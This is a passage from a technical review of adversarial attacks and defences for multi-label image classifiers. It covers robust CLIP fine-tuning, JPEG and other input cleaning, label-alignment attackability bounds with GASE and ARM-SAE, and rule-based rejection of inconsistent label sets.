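- TeCoA pulls it towards the text vector of the correct label.
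- FARE keeps it close to the vector of the original image.
- TGA-ZSR uses the text to guide which parts of the image the model attends to.
- UCAT, Lu and colleagues' own method, combines TeCoA's loss with a penalty on changes to the scores of all labels.

UCAT's penalty covers the overall size of the label scores as well as their relative values, which matters for multi-label use. A softmax shows only how labels compare with each other, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. UCAT converts each similarity s into an amount of evidence, exp((s + 1)/0.07), and penalises differences in evidence between the clean image and the attacked one. Adding this penalty to TeCoA's loss mainly reduced the drop in clean accuracy. On 16 single-label datasets, average clean accuracy rose from 43.8% to 54.2%, but accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, rose only from 28.7% to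 30.6%.

For the multi-label test, Lu and colleagues ran two 100-step attacks on MS-COCO with ℓ∞ budgets of one, two and four grey levels. The first used Carlini and Wagner's loss (CW), and the second was PGD on the binary cross-entropy of all target labels together. The table gives mAP in percent for plain CLIP and four of the six fine-tuned models.

| Model | Clean | CW, 1/255 | CW, 2/255 | CW, 4/255 | Joint PGD, 1/255 | Joint PGD, 2/255 | Joint PGD, 4/255 |
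|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 52.0 | 17.7 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 40.2 | 24.9 | 11.3 |
| TeCoA | 46.3 | 37.3 | 27.9 | 17.6 | 38.9 | 42.1 | 31.3 |
| FARE | 49.2 | 29.2 | 16.2 | 8.1 | 43.3 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| TGA-ZSR | 48.6 | 38.2 | 29.0 | 15.2 | 44.6 | 42.8 | 29.2 |
| UCAT | 47.1 | 37.6 | 29.3 | 14.6 | 44.3 | 39.9 | 28.0 |

Adversarial fine-tuning clearly helped. A change of one grey level reduced plain CLIP's mAP by two thirds, but TGA-ZSR's by only about a fifth. At four grey levels, plain CLIP scored 3.8%, close to the 3.6% or so expected from a random ranking. TeCoA did best at that budget, with 17.6%, which is still too low for most uses. All of these models also score low on clean images compared with a classifier trained on MS-COCO with the asymmetric loss, which reaches 86.6%.

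The ranking of methods depends on the metric. UCAT had no clear lead on mAP, but it had the highest F1 under the CW attack when each model returned its top three labels. At a budget of one grey level, UCAT reached 37.0%, compared with 33.9% for FARE and 30.6% for TeCoA. TeCoA had good mAP at larger budgets, but its top-three F1 on clean images was only 34.1%, compared with 45.9% for plain CLIP. No tests used a threshold rule to select labels.

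Measured by mAP, the joint attack was weaker than CW against all seven models at every budget, although Lu and colleagues describe it as the stronger of the two. At one grey level, plain CLIP scored 40.2% under the joint attack and only 17.7% under CW. This is consistent with adding up the losses making an attack less effective, as in the two-label example. But the attacks also used different loss functions, and the paper is inconsistent about whether CW targeted one label at a time or several, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

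Saturation is another possible explanation. CLIP divides each cosine similarity by a small number, often about 0.01, which turns a similarity of 0.25 into a logit of 25. The sigmoid of 25 is so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient for a true label is nearly zero. If the attack used the scores in this form, it would have had almost no gradient to follow when trying to hide true labels.

Either the joint attack was far from the worst case or some of its published figures are wrong. TeCoA's mAP rose from 38.9% to 42.1% when the budget doubled from one grey level to two, although every change allowed at one grey level is also allowed at two. Its top-three F1 at one grey level was 39.6%, higher than on clean images. The CW results are a better guide, but they too are only upper bounds on robustness.

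The MS-COCO test did not include AutoAttack, a stronger attack that might lower the results considerably. Lu and colleagues did run AutoAttack on the 16 single-label datasets. One of the fine-tuned models, PMG-AFT, had an average accuracy of 31.6% under PGD but only 17.9% under AutoAttack. UCAT barely changed, from 32.2% to 30.6%.

The researchers fine-tuned all six models on TinyImageNet, which has one label per image. The results show that robustness learned on single-label images partly carries over to photographs with several objects. The experiments did not test the multi-label objective, and none of the models compared was trained against attacks on sets of labels.

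### Clean accuracy and missing benchmarks

Some papers use multi-label adversarial training for purposes other than security. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *The Demon is in Ambiguity*, trained a model to name the activity in a photograph. A classroom photograph may show teaching, studying and writing at once, but each training image was labeled with only one of 504 verbs. The researchers added FGSM and PGD examples to the training data as difficult cases, to smooth the boundaries between verbs with similar meanings. Together with a network that represents relations between verbs, this raised mAP by more than 3% on a new test set of 25,200 images. That test measured ordinary recognition, not performance under attack.

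There is also less relevant research than citations suggest. Jia and colleagues, in their paper on MultiGuard, and Song and colleagues both cite a 2017 paper by Wu, Bamman and Russell, *Adversarial training for relation extraction*, as prior work on adversarial training for multi-label classifiers. That paper deals with identifying relations between people, places and other entities in text. Several relations can hold at once, so the task is multi-label, but the results do not show whether the method protects an image classifier.

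Multi-label defences have no common benchmark. The chest X-ray study reports AUC for six labels, while the CLIP study reports mAP and top-three scores for 80 labels. Recent attack papers by Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues share datasets and models, but the models are undefended. Work on robust CLIP models has a more settled procedure for training and testing, but it mostly uses single-label data. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), for example, fine-tunes on ImageNet and tests on ImageNet and 14 other recognition datasets. A useful multi-label benchmark would train versions of the same network on VOC or MS-COCO, using a different attack for each (summed, single-label or random-label), and test every version against attackers who hide, add or replace labels.

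### JPEG compression and other input cleaning

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are larger for fine patterns, because people hardly notice errors in them. Adversarial changes often consist of fine patterns, so rounding can remove them.

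Suppose the step for one pattern is 40 and its strength in the original image is 12. Since 12/40 rounds to 0, compression removes the pattern. If an attacker raises the strength to 17, the result is still 0 and the attack has no effect. If the attacker raises it to 21, the result rounds to 1 and the pattern's strength in the decompressed image is 40, so compression has enlarged the attacker's change.

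Song and colleagues tested this defence on VOC 2007. They saved images attacked with ML-CW and Rank II in a lossless format and then compressed them as JPEGs. Their only evidence that compression weakened the "person" and "sheep" attacks is histograms showing that the model's scores moved closer to those for the original images. They gave no success rates after compression, so it's unclear how many labels returned to their correct values. They noted that the defence did not always work, especially against larger changes. In their test, the attacker did not know that the defender would compress the images.

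Earlier single-label research had found similar limits. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) reported that compression often reversed small one-step attacks but failed as the changes grew, and concluded that compression alone could not protect a model. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) found that standard JPEG did not stop newer, stronger attacks.

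An adaptive attacker would include the compression in the attack. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. The attacker can get around this by compressing the image normally when computing the model's scores, but treating the rounding as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. *Feature Distillation* (2018) describes BPDA, a general attack of this kind that computes the gradient on the image after the defence has processed it.

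*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses the same approach to protect personal photographs. It adds changes meant to stop people from using the photographs to make deepfakes, and shifts these changes into coarser patterns that survive JPEG compression. An attacker could do the same to fool a classifier. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) did this with an approximation of JPEG, though the resulting images no longer fooled the model if the defender skipped the compression. An attacker who doesn't know whether the defender will compress the images could optimise for both cases at once.

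Other ways of cleaning the input have the same weakness. *GAMA* (2022) trained a network on VOC scenes to generate attacks. These attacks withstood median blurring and a learned image purifier better than earlier attacks did. The test targeted single-label ImageNet models.

Rao and colleagues tested pixel deflection on chest X-rays. This defence replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. The average AUC was about 0.69 under attack and 0.70 on unattacked images. Without the defence, the same network achieved 0.878 on unattacked images, so pixel deflection lowered the AUC far more than the attacks then did. The attacker had also computed the changes to the images for the network alone. An adaptive attacker would compute the gradient through pixel deflection as well, averaging it over many random choices of pixels.

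The study then combined pixel deflection with adversarial training. Above a budget of about 0.03, or eight grey levels, the combination had a higher AUC than adversarial training alone. However, the researchers attacked the adversarially trained model with full access to it, whereas they tested the combination on images made to fool an undefended network. The apparent advantage at larger budgets may therefore come from the weaker attack.

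## How shared features spread an attack across labels

A multi-label network usually computes one set of features from an image and scores every label from it, so labels that often occur together come to rely on the same features. This improves accuracy on clean images because, for example, cars and road markings are evidence of a traffic light that is small and blurred. It can also help an attacker, because a change that weakens the shared features lowers several scores at once.

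### Two labels, aligned or orthogonal

A linear model with two labels shows the effect. Each label has its own weight vector w of length 1, and the model returns the label if its score, w·x, is above 0. Suppose both labels apply to an image and both scores are 0.5.

To remove label 1 with the smallest ℓ2 change, the attacker moves the image by 0.5 opposite to w₁. This lowers label 2's score by 0.5 times the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. If w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), the cosine is 0 and label 2's score stays the same. If w₂ = (0.8, 0.6) instead, the cosine is 0.8 and label 2's score falls to 0.1. To remove both labels, the attacker moves the image opposite to w₁ + w₂ by 0.5 × √(2/(1 + cosine)).

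| Cosine | Change that removes label 1 | Label 2's score afterwards | Change that removes both | Change that removes label 1 and leaves label 2's score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can remove both labels if the weights are aligned, but only one of them if the weights are orthogonal.

Alignment helps the attacker only when the two labels are both present or both absent. If label 2 did not apply and had a score of −0.5, the attacker would have to lower label 1's score and raise label 2's. With a cosine of 0.8, that takes a change of size 1.58, three times the size needed to remove both labels when both are present.

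### Attackability and the worst set of labels

Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, define a classifier's attackability as its expected worst-case misclassification loss under a budget:

E [ max over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of loss( h(x + r), y ) ]

Here h is the classifier, r is the attacker's change to the image, and E is the average over images x with true labels y. If the loss counts wrong labels, attackability is the average number of labels an attacker can make wrong. For the image above, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 can make two labels wrong if the weights are aligned, but only one if they are orthogonal.

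To compute the maximum, an evaluator has to find the largest set of labels that one change to the image within the budget can flip. With MS-COCO's 80 labels there are about 10²⁴ possible sets, and the problem is NP-hard. Greedy search instead starts with an empty set, repeatedly adds the label that requires the smallest increase in the size of the change, and stops when the change exceeds the budget.

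Even this is slow if the evaluator runs a trial attack for every candidate label, since reaching a set of ten labels out of 20 takes 164 attacks. Yang and colleagues' faster version, Greedy Attack Space Expansion (GASE), replaces the trial attacks with an estimate, which is the label's score divided by the length of that score's gradient. In a linear model, this is the distance to the label's decision boundary. GASE picks a label with one of the smallest estimates, runs a single targeted attack on the enlarged set, and repeats, so a set of ten labels takes nine attacks. The search automatically takes advantage of alignment. In the example, after the attacker removes label 1, the distance to label 2's boundary is 0.1 with aligned weights and 0.5 with orthogonal ones.

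Randomized greedy search provably achieves at least a quarter of the best possible value of the number of flipped labels minus the squared size of the change to the image. The guarantee doesn't cover the number of flipped labels alone, and the proof treats the classifier as linear near the image. For a deep network, GASE gives only a lower bound on attackability, since a better search might flip more labels.

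In tests on four datasets, GASE flipped about as many labels as the slow greedy search. Both did much better than choosing labels at random, ranking them once at the start, or following the gradient of the total loss. Following the gradient did badly partly because an attacker can raise the total loss without flipping any more labels, by making the model more confident in its existing mistakes.

### Low-rank weights

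The 2020 paper also gives an upper bound on attackability, which has two main parts for a linear classifier. The first part is the worst-case loss on the training data, which is at most the clean loss plus the budget times the spectral norm of the weight matrix (or times 1 if the norm is smaller). The spectral norm is the most the matrix can stretch any input. The second part is the gap between training data and new data, which grows with the square root of the matrix's rank. The rank is the number of independent directions among the labels' weight vectors, so 20 vectors that all lie in one plane have rank 2. Yang and colleagues derive a similar bound for neural networks, using the rank and spectral norm of every layer.

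They conclude that adversarial training should help by reducing the worst-case training loss, and low-rank weights by reducing the gap. But the same rank term appears in their bound for unattacked images, so the bound supports low rank as a way to limit overfitting, not specifically as a defence.

One defence penalised the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, the sum of its singular values, which tends to lower the matrix's rank. In neural networks, the penalty was applied only to the last layer. It affected attackability much more than adversarial training, which had little effect on its own, but combining the two worked best.

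*Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports GASE results at five penalty strengths. The table shows some of these beside the clean scores from the 2020 paper, which used the same datasets and types of model. Creepware contains 966 surveillance apps with 16 labels, which a linear support vector machine classified from text and service-access features. Planet contains 40,479 satellite images with 17 labels. Inception v3 classified the images in both image datasets. Micro-F1 is the overall F1 score, and macro-F1 is the average of the per-class scores.

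| Dataset and budget | Penalty strength | Wrong labels under attack | Clean micro-F1 | Clean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware, 0.5 | 0 | 13.5 | 0.760 | 0.662 |
| | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.752 | 0.620 |
| | 0.01 | 4.3 | 0.600 | 0.343 |
| VOC 2012, 10 | 0 | 10.8 | 0.827 | 0.736 |
| | 0.01 | 8.5 | 0.819 | 0.709 |
| | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.602 | 0.143 |
| Planet, 2 | 0 | 13.1 | 0.822 | 0.361 |
| | 0.01 | 10.5 | 0.819 | 0.347 |
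| | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.695 | 0.192 |

On Creepware, a moderate penalty halved attackability with little loss of classification performance. On the photographs, a penalty of 0.01 removed only about a fifth of the errors, and the larger reduction came only when the classifier had stopped recognising most labels reliably. Attackability can fall for trivial reasons. For example, a model that never returned any label would score about 1.4 on VOC 2012, the average number of true labels per image, whatever the attack budget.

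The protection seen with low-rank weights also conflicts with the idea that alignment spreads attacks. For two weight vectors of length 1, the nuclear norm is 2 if they are orthogonal, 1.79 if their cosine is 0.8 and 1.41 if they are identical, so at a fixed length the nuclear-norm penalty pushes the vectors together. The protection in these experiments probably has another cause, such as less overfitting or scores that depend less on the image. Neither paper reports how aligned the weights of the low-rank models were.

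### A bound that measures transfer

The 2021 paper addresses alignment directly. For a linear classifier trained on n examples, its bound is

R(ε) ≤ R_train(ε) + √( (2/n) · I · E[ sup (loss + C·ε)² ] )

R(ε) is the expected worst-case loss on new data under budget ε, and R_train(ε) is the same quantity on the training data. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the trained classifier reveals about which examples it was trained on, and is high when a model memorises its training data. The expression inside E is the squared loss an attacker could cause on an example, and "sup" takes the largest value over all the weights training might produce.

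C measures transfer between labels:

C = max over label sets S of ‖ Σ yⱼwⱼ ‖₂, summed over the labels j in S

Here yⱼ is 1 for a label that applies and −1 for one that does not. C is the fastest rate at which a single change can raise the combined loss of any group of labels. In the two-label example, C is 1.41 with orthogonal weights and 1.90 with a cosine of 0.8. On the training data, R_train(ε) exceeds the clean loss by at most C·ε, averaged over the examples.

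According to Yang and colleagues, alignment raises C but lowers their upper limit on I, because aligned weight vectors leave less uncertainty about what the model will learn. In a later talk, *To Encourage or to Restrict*, Zhuo Yang concluded that developers should exploit label dependency for clean accuracy but restrict it for robustness. The mathematics does not fully establish this trade-off, because the upper bound on risk can rise without the risk itself rising, and the upper limit on I can fall without I itself falling.

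### The regulariser

C covers only the last layer, and it ignores how close each label is to its threshold. For training, the researchers therefore use the gradient of each label's score with respect to the input, ∇hⱼ(x), which depends on the whole network. They add this penalty to the usual loss:

λ × average over x of [ max over S of ‖ Σ yⱼ∇hⱼ(x) / max( exp(yⱼhⱼ(x)), 0.01 ) ‖₂ ]

The penalty is large when the gradients of several labels are long and point the same way. The exponential gives more weight to labels that are easy to flip or already wrong. The weight is 0.05 for a label on the correct side of its threshold by 3, 1 for a label at the threshold, and 20 for a label on the wrong side by 3. The constant 0.01 caps the weight at 100. A greedy search builds the set of labels S, adding labels until the combined vector stops getting longer. The full method is called ARM-SAE, after the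 "soft attackability estimator" on which the penalty is based.

That estimator divides each gradient by the label's score instead of the exponential, and it can be computed without running an attack or setting a budget. On each dataset, it ranked five models with increasing nuclear-norm penalties in the same order as GASE did. This is a weak check, since any quantity that fell steadily as the penalty increased would have produced the same ranking.

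The main experiment compared ARM-SAE with four other penalties. Micro-F1 under attack was as follows:

| Dataset | Budget | None | L2 norm of weights | Nuclear norm | Each label's gradient separately | C, last layer only | ARM-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Creepware | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| VOC 2012 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
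| VOC 2012 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Planet | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Planet | 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Penalizing each label's gradient separately shortens the gradients but ignores their alignment. ARM-SAE beat this penalty by 0.03 to 0.09 in every row, which is the best direct evidence that alignment matters. The comparison did not include adversarial training.

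None of these models was robust in absolute terms. At an attack budget of 1, ARM-SAE's micro-F1 on VOC was 0.30, while the undefended classifier scored 0.83 on clean images. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so this budget equals an ℓ2 change of 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale, the radius that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet.

The researchers report the loss in clean accuracy only for Creepware. As they increased λ, the average absolute cosine between weight vectors fell from 0.23 to 0.12. Micro-F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.53 under attack but fell from 0.76 to 0.70 on clean data. Macro-F1 rose by only 0.09 under attack and fell from 0.66 to 0.46 on clean data. Without similar figures for VOC and Planet, we can't judge whether ARM-SAE's lead there justifies any loss in clean accuracy.

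### Fewer joint failures or less risk?

Reducing transfer makes it harder to flip many labels at once, but may not make it harder to flip one. In the two-label example, the attacker needs a change of 0.5 to cause the first error whether or not the weights are aligned. Protection against joint failures is also limited. If 20 labels have orthogonal weights and equal scores, the change needed to flip all of them is only √20, or about 4.5, times as large as the change needed to flip one.

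Separate labels help an attacker who wants to remove one label and leave the others alone. In the last column of the two-label table, this attack takes a change of 0.50 with orthogonal weights and 0.83 with aligned ones. ARM-SAE could therefore make it easier to hide a single pedestrian while making it harder to corrupt the whole label set. Yang and colleagues tested only attacks that aimed to flip as many labels as possible.

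Research on networks that perform several tasks at once, such as estimating depth and outlining objects, gives mixed evidence. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proved under simplifying assumptions that a network's vulnerability to an attack on all its tasks falls as 1/√M when the gradients of its M tasks are uncorrelated. With 20 tasks, the vulnerability is 22% of that for one task, but it rises to 72% if every pair of gradients has a correlation of 0.5. The theorem concerns the average loss over all tasks, but in their experiments, training on an extra task also helped when the attacker targeted only the main one, improving the overlap between predicted and true object outlines by up to 6 percentage points.

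Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated this work with more models and attacks. They confirmed the benefit against ℓ2 attacks but found no reliable benefit against ℓ∞ attacks. When the attacker targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task models built on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts. Robustness depended more on the most vulnerable task than on the number of tasks or the correlation between them.

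They also found a defence that worked only against a weak attack. In a depth model with object outlining as the extra task, changing the weights of the two losses reduced the error increase under PGD from 5.7 times the clean error to 1.3 times. Under Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, the same change raised the increase from 17.2 times to 18.3 times. ARM-SAE needs a similar test because its penalty shrinks the gradients that attackers follow, which could cause gradient masking. Yang and colleagues report no results for Auto-PGD or for attacks transferred from another model.

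Choosing the extra tasks carefully may still help. *GAT* (2023) combined selected tasks with adversarial training and raised AUC under attack from 50% to 83% on the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert.

### Newer classifiers

ARM-SAE's largest test had 20 labels and an Inception v3 network, but there is some evidence on how far attacks spread in newer classifiers. Mahmood and Elhamifar attacked one label at a time on VOC without trying to protect the others. The attacks also flipped 4.9% of unrelated labels in ML-GCN, 4.6% in a network trained with the asymmetric loss and 5.3% in ML-Decoder. With 35 labels, including general ones such as "vehicle", this is fewer than two labels per image on average. ML-GCN's rate was close to the other two even though its architecture includes label relations. These rates exclude related labels, where shared features should matter most.

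An attacker can also flip several labels without relying on transfer between them. In later work, Mahmood and Elhamifar did this by adding together reusable perturbations, each made for a single label.

Scaling up ARM-SAE would also take a lot of computation. The penalty needs a separate gradient for every label, so an MS-COCO classifier would need 80 gradients per training image, and the defender would then have to differentiate through them to update the weights.

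## Rejecting label sets that break known rules

Some combinations of labels cannot be right. Every cat is an animal, so a classifier that returns "cat" without "animal" is wrong about at least one of the two labels. An attacker who changes one label and ignores the rest may cause this kind of contradiction. A defender can check each prediction for contradictions and, if there is one, reject the image instead of giving an answer.

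*Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a full defence. It uses the same rules to train the classifier and then to decide which images to reject. Neither step needs adversarial examples.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

A logical rule is either true or false, but a classifier's scores can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A t-norm is a function that extends the logical "and" to these scores. Melacci and colleagues use the product t-norm, in which the truth of "A and B" is the product of the two scores, and the truth of "not A" is 1 minus A's score.

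The rule "cat implies animal" fails when "cat" is true and "animal" is not. Its penalty is therefore cat × (1 − animal). If "cat" has a score of 0.9 and "animal" a score of 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. If "animal" also has a score of 0.9, the penalty is 0.09.

The paper illustrates the defence with four labels and four rules:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Cat implies animal | cat × (1 − animal) |
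| Motorbike implies vehicle | motorbike × (1 − vehicle) |
| Vehicle implies not animal | vehicle × animal |
| At least one label applies | (1 − cat) × (1 − animal) × (1 − motorbike) × (1 − vehicle) |

An implication holds whenever its condition is false, so without the last rule, an attacker could satisfy all the others by pushing every score to zero.

Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to detect a cat in a photograph of a motorbike. Every score in this example is either 0.9 or 0.1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

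| Change | Cat | Animal | Motorbike | Vehicle | Rule with the largest penalty | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | none stands out | 0.28 |
| Raise "cat" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | cat implies animal (0.81) | 0.99 |
| Raise "animal" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | vehicle implies not animal (0.81) | 0.99 |
| Lower "vehicle" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | motorbike implies vehicle (0.81) | 0.99 |
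| Lower "motorbike" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | none stands out | 0.28 |

Each repair breaks another rule until all four labels have changed. A defender who rejected images with a total penalty above 0.5 would catch the attack at every intermediate stage. The final prediction, "cat" and "animal", is wrong but has the same penalty as the correct one, so it would pass.

These rules do not stop an attacker who only wants to hide the motorbike. Lowering its score from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the total penalty from 0.28 to 0.26, because a vehicle does not have to be a motorbike.

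### Training with rules and setting a threshold

During training, the defender minimises

supervised loss + λ × average over training images of Σ μₕ × penaltyₕ

The supervised loss measures errors on the known labels, μₕ is the weight of rule h, and λ sets the overall importance of the rules. The researchers chose the λ that gave the best classification performance in cross-validation.

Rules add information to training only if some labels are missing, since complete labels already show that every cat is an animal. The experiments therefore used labels for only 30% of the training images. In one dataset, even those images lacked 90% of their individual labels. The rules still apply to an unlabelled image, because the penalty depends only on the classifier's scores.

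At test time, the defence takes three steps:

1. The classifier computes its scores for the image as usual.
2. The defender adds up the weighted rule penalties for those scores.
3. If the total exceeds a threshold τ, the defender rejects the image.

The researchers set τ so that the defence rejected about 10% of unattacked validation images. Rejection requires only one run of the network and no extra training, and it also works with a classifier trained without the rules.

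The method relies on the rules being soft. Training encourages the classifier to follow them on images like those in the training set, but does not force it to follow them on all images. Penalties should therefore be low on ordinary images and higher on the unusual ones that attackers produce.

*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2019) gives an example of how hard rules can make an attack worse. A model reads two handwritten digits that are known to add up to 5. The true digits are 1 and 4, but the second image is so unclear that the model barely prefers 4 to the alternatives. An attacker changes the first image so that it looks like a 2. If the model doesn't have to follow the rule, it answers 2 and 4, which is half right, and the incorrect sum could expose the attack. If it does have to follow the rule, it answers 2 and 3 with a probability of about 0.9. Both digits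 are then wrong, and the sum no longer reveals the attack because it is 5, as expected.

### Pairing

Rejection can only work if attacked images tend to have higher penalties than ordinary ones. Melacci and colleagues call the classifier's labels "strongly paired" when this is not the case. Formally, they compare two averages:

ζ = | average penalty near the training data − average penalty on the training data |

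The first average is over points spread evenly through the region around the training data. If ζ is close to zero, the labels are strongly paired and no threshold can separate the two groups. For example, a threshold could separate groups with average penalties of 0.2 and 0.9, but not groups with averages of 0.20 and 0.21.

Shared features are one likely reason that attacks pass a rule check, because the alignment that spreads an attack across labels can also keep those labels consistent with the rules. An attacker who raises the score for "cat" may also raise the score for "animal", and so satisfy "cat implies animal" without trying. Yang and colleagues' regulariser reduces this alignment, so it might make rejection more effective, but neither team tested the combination.

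Rejection can fail even when ζ is large, because ζ describes the average point near the data, and an attacker can search for the exceptional points where a wrong prediction satisfies every rule. Pairing is also hard to predict before training, since it depends on what the network learns.

### The ANIMALS experiment

The defence did best on ANIMALS, a set of about 8,300 ImageNet photographs. Its 33 labels are seven animals, such as "albatross" and "zebra", and 26 properties and broader groups, such as "hoofs" and "carnivore". The rules include 16 implications from a textbook example, such as "a bird that is a good flier is an albatross". Another rule requires exactly one of the seven animals to be present.

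The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with a new last layer and a fine-tuned final convolutional layer. The main test allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5 and measured how often the classifier identified the correct animal among the seven.

The researchers designed a knowledge-aware attack, MKA, to test the defence against an informed attacker. It pushes the scores of a present and an absent label towards the wrong side of the threshold, and adds the total rule penalty to the quantity being minimised, so it searches for a wrong answer that obeys the rules. In one example, the attack first turned "albatross" into "ostrich", which raised the penalty. Later steps brought the penalty back below τ without changing the "ostrich" prediction.

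The table gives accuracy in percent. APGD-CE and APGD-T are versions of Auto-PGD that ignore the rules. APGD-CE succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while APGD-T targets specific wrong classes one at a time. The last column gives accuracy against attacks transferred from a substitute model by an attacker who did not know the rules.

| Model | Clean | MKA, full access | APGD-CE, full access | APGD-T, full access | MKA without rules, transferred |
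|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.6 | 25.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 | 51.2 |
| Rules in training only | 99.1 | 31.7 | 51.1 | 18.0 | 76.7 |
| Rejection only | 92.7 | 39.3 | 36.8 | 90.0 | 88.9 |
| Rules in training and rejection | 93.2 | 60.7 | 66.6 | 97.3 | 98.3 |

Under the knowledge-aware attack, the full defence raised accuracy from 25.6% to 60.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.6% to 93.2%. Combining the two uses of the rules produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, plausibly because training with the rules cut the average penalty on unattacked test images from 0.38 to 0.09, which allows a lower threshold.

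However, the researchers counted a rejection as correct if the image had been attacked and as an error if it had not. The 60.7% accuracy is therefore the share of attacked images that the model either classified correctly or rejected. The model misclassified the other 39.3% without rejecting them.

This scoring explains why the full defence did better under APGD-T (97.3%) than on clean images (93.2%). Without rejection, the same attack reduced the rule-trained model to 18.0%, so most of the 97.3% must be rejections. Rejecting an image is often much safer than giving it a wrong label, but it leaves a user who needs an answer without one.

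The real worst case is probably below 60.7%. APGD-T did more damage than MKA on both models without rejection, which suggests MKA is a weaker search method. APGD-T failed against the full defence because it ignored the rules, which made its adversarial examples detectable. The obvious next test is to add the rule penalty to APGD-T, but the study does not include it.

The comparison with another detector, neural rejection, is also uneven. This detector rejects images whose internal features are far from those of the training data. Added to the plain fine-tuned network, it scored 37.3% under MKA, well below the full rule-based defence. But it kept clean accuracy at 98.6%, so it was rejecting far fewer ordinary images than the rule-based defence. A stricter threshold would probably have raised its score under attack.

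### How much depends on exclusive labels

Each image in ANIMALS has exactly one of seven animals, so in that respect it is a single-label problem. The rule enforcing this had ten times the weight of most other rules. If an attack stops where two animals have equal scores and the other five have scores of zero, the weighted penalty for this rule alone is at least 5.6. The average total penalty on unattacked images is 0.09 under the rule-trained model. Attacks that barely cross the boundary between two animals are therefore easy to catch. No such rule applies to street photographs, because a person, a bicycle and a car can all be present.

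CIFAR-100 is a single-label problem in the same sense. It has 100 specific classes, such as "shark" and "rose", and 20 broader ones, such as "fish" and "flowers". The rules tie each specific class to its broader class and allow only one class at each level. Only 100 of the 2¹²⁰ possible label sets satisfy the rules, yet the defence was much less effective than on ANIMALS. With a budget of 0.03, the full defence raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy under MKA from 29.0% to 37.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 59.4% to 56.7%.

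The researchers traced the weaker result to a link the network had learned between specific classes and their broader classes, whose scores tended to move together. Attacked images often received high scores for both a wrong specific class and the broader class that matched it, so the predicted labels were still consistent with the rules.

The CIFAR-100 attack budget was also very small. In an ordinary image file of 32 by 32 pixels, an ℓ2 change of 0.03 can alter only 58 of the 3,072 pixel values by one grey level each. The results are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against larger changes, and even at this budget the full defence still gave wrong answers for most attacked images.

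PASCAL-Part is the only one of the three datasets in which several main labels can apply at once. It has 20 objects and 44 parts, with rules such as "a handlebar implies a bicycle or a motorbike". Rejection helped against transferred attacks, but it worked better with the plain classifier than with the one trained on the rules. According to Melacci and colleagues, small parts are hard to recognise, and false detections of parts disrupted the training with rules. Attackers with full access to the model greatly reduced the benefit of rejection.

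Many PASCAL-Part rules are also easy to satisfy. For example, the rule "a motorbike implies a wheel, a headlight, a handlebar or a saddle" requires only one of the four parts. If it required all four, an attacker adding a false motorbike label would also have to add a label for every missing part. But that rule would be false for many real photographs, in which some parts are hidden.

### Checking labels against WordNet

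*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) uses a much simpler rule check, which looks only at the final yes/no predictions and so has no penalties or threshold. The relations between labels come from WordNet, a public database of English words that records, for instance, that a car is a kind of vehicle. The paper also adds general labels such as "vehicle" and "organism", expanding VOC from 20 labels to 35 and NUS-WIDE to 116.

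A prediction passes if, for every general label it contains, it also contains at least one of the more specific labels directly below that label. For example, a prediction with "wheeled vehicle" must also include "bicycle" or "motor vehicle". The paper's second condition, that a general label must be absent when all the labels directly below it are absent, is logically equivalent to the first. As written, the check would accept "bicycle" without "wheeled vehicle", even though the paper gives that contradiction as an example of a possible attack.

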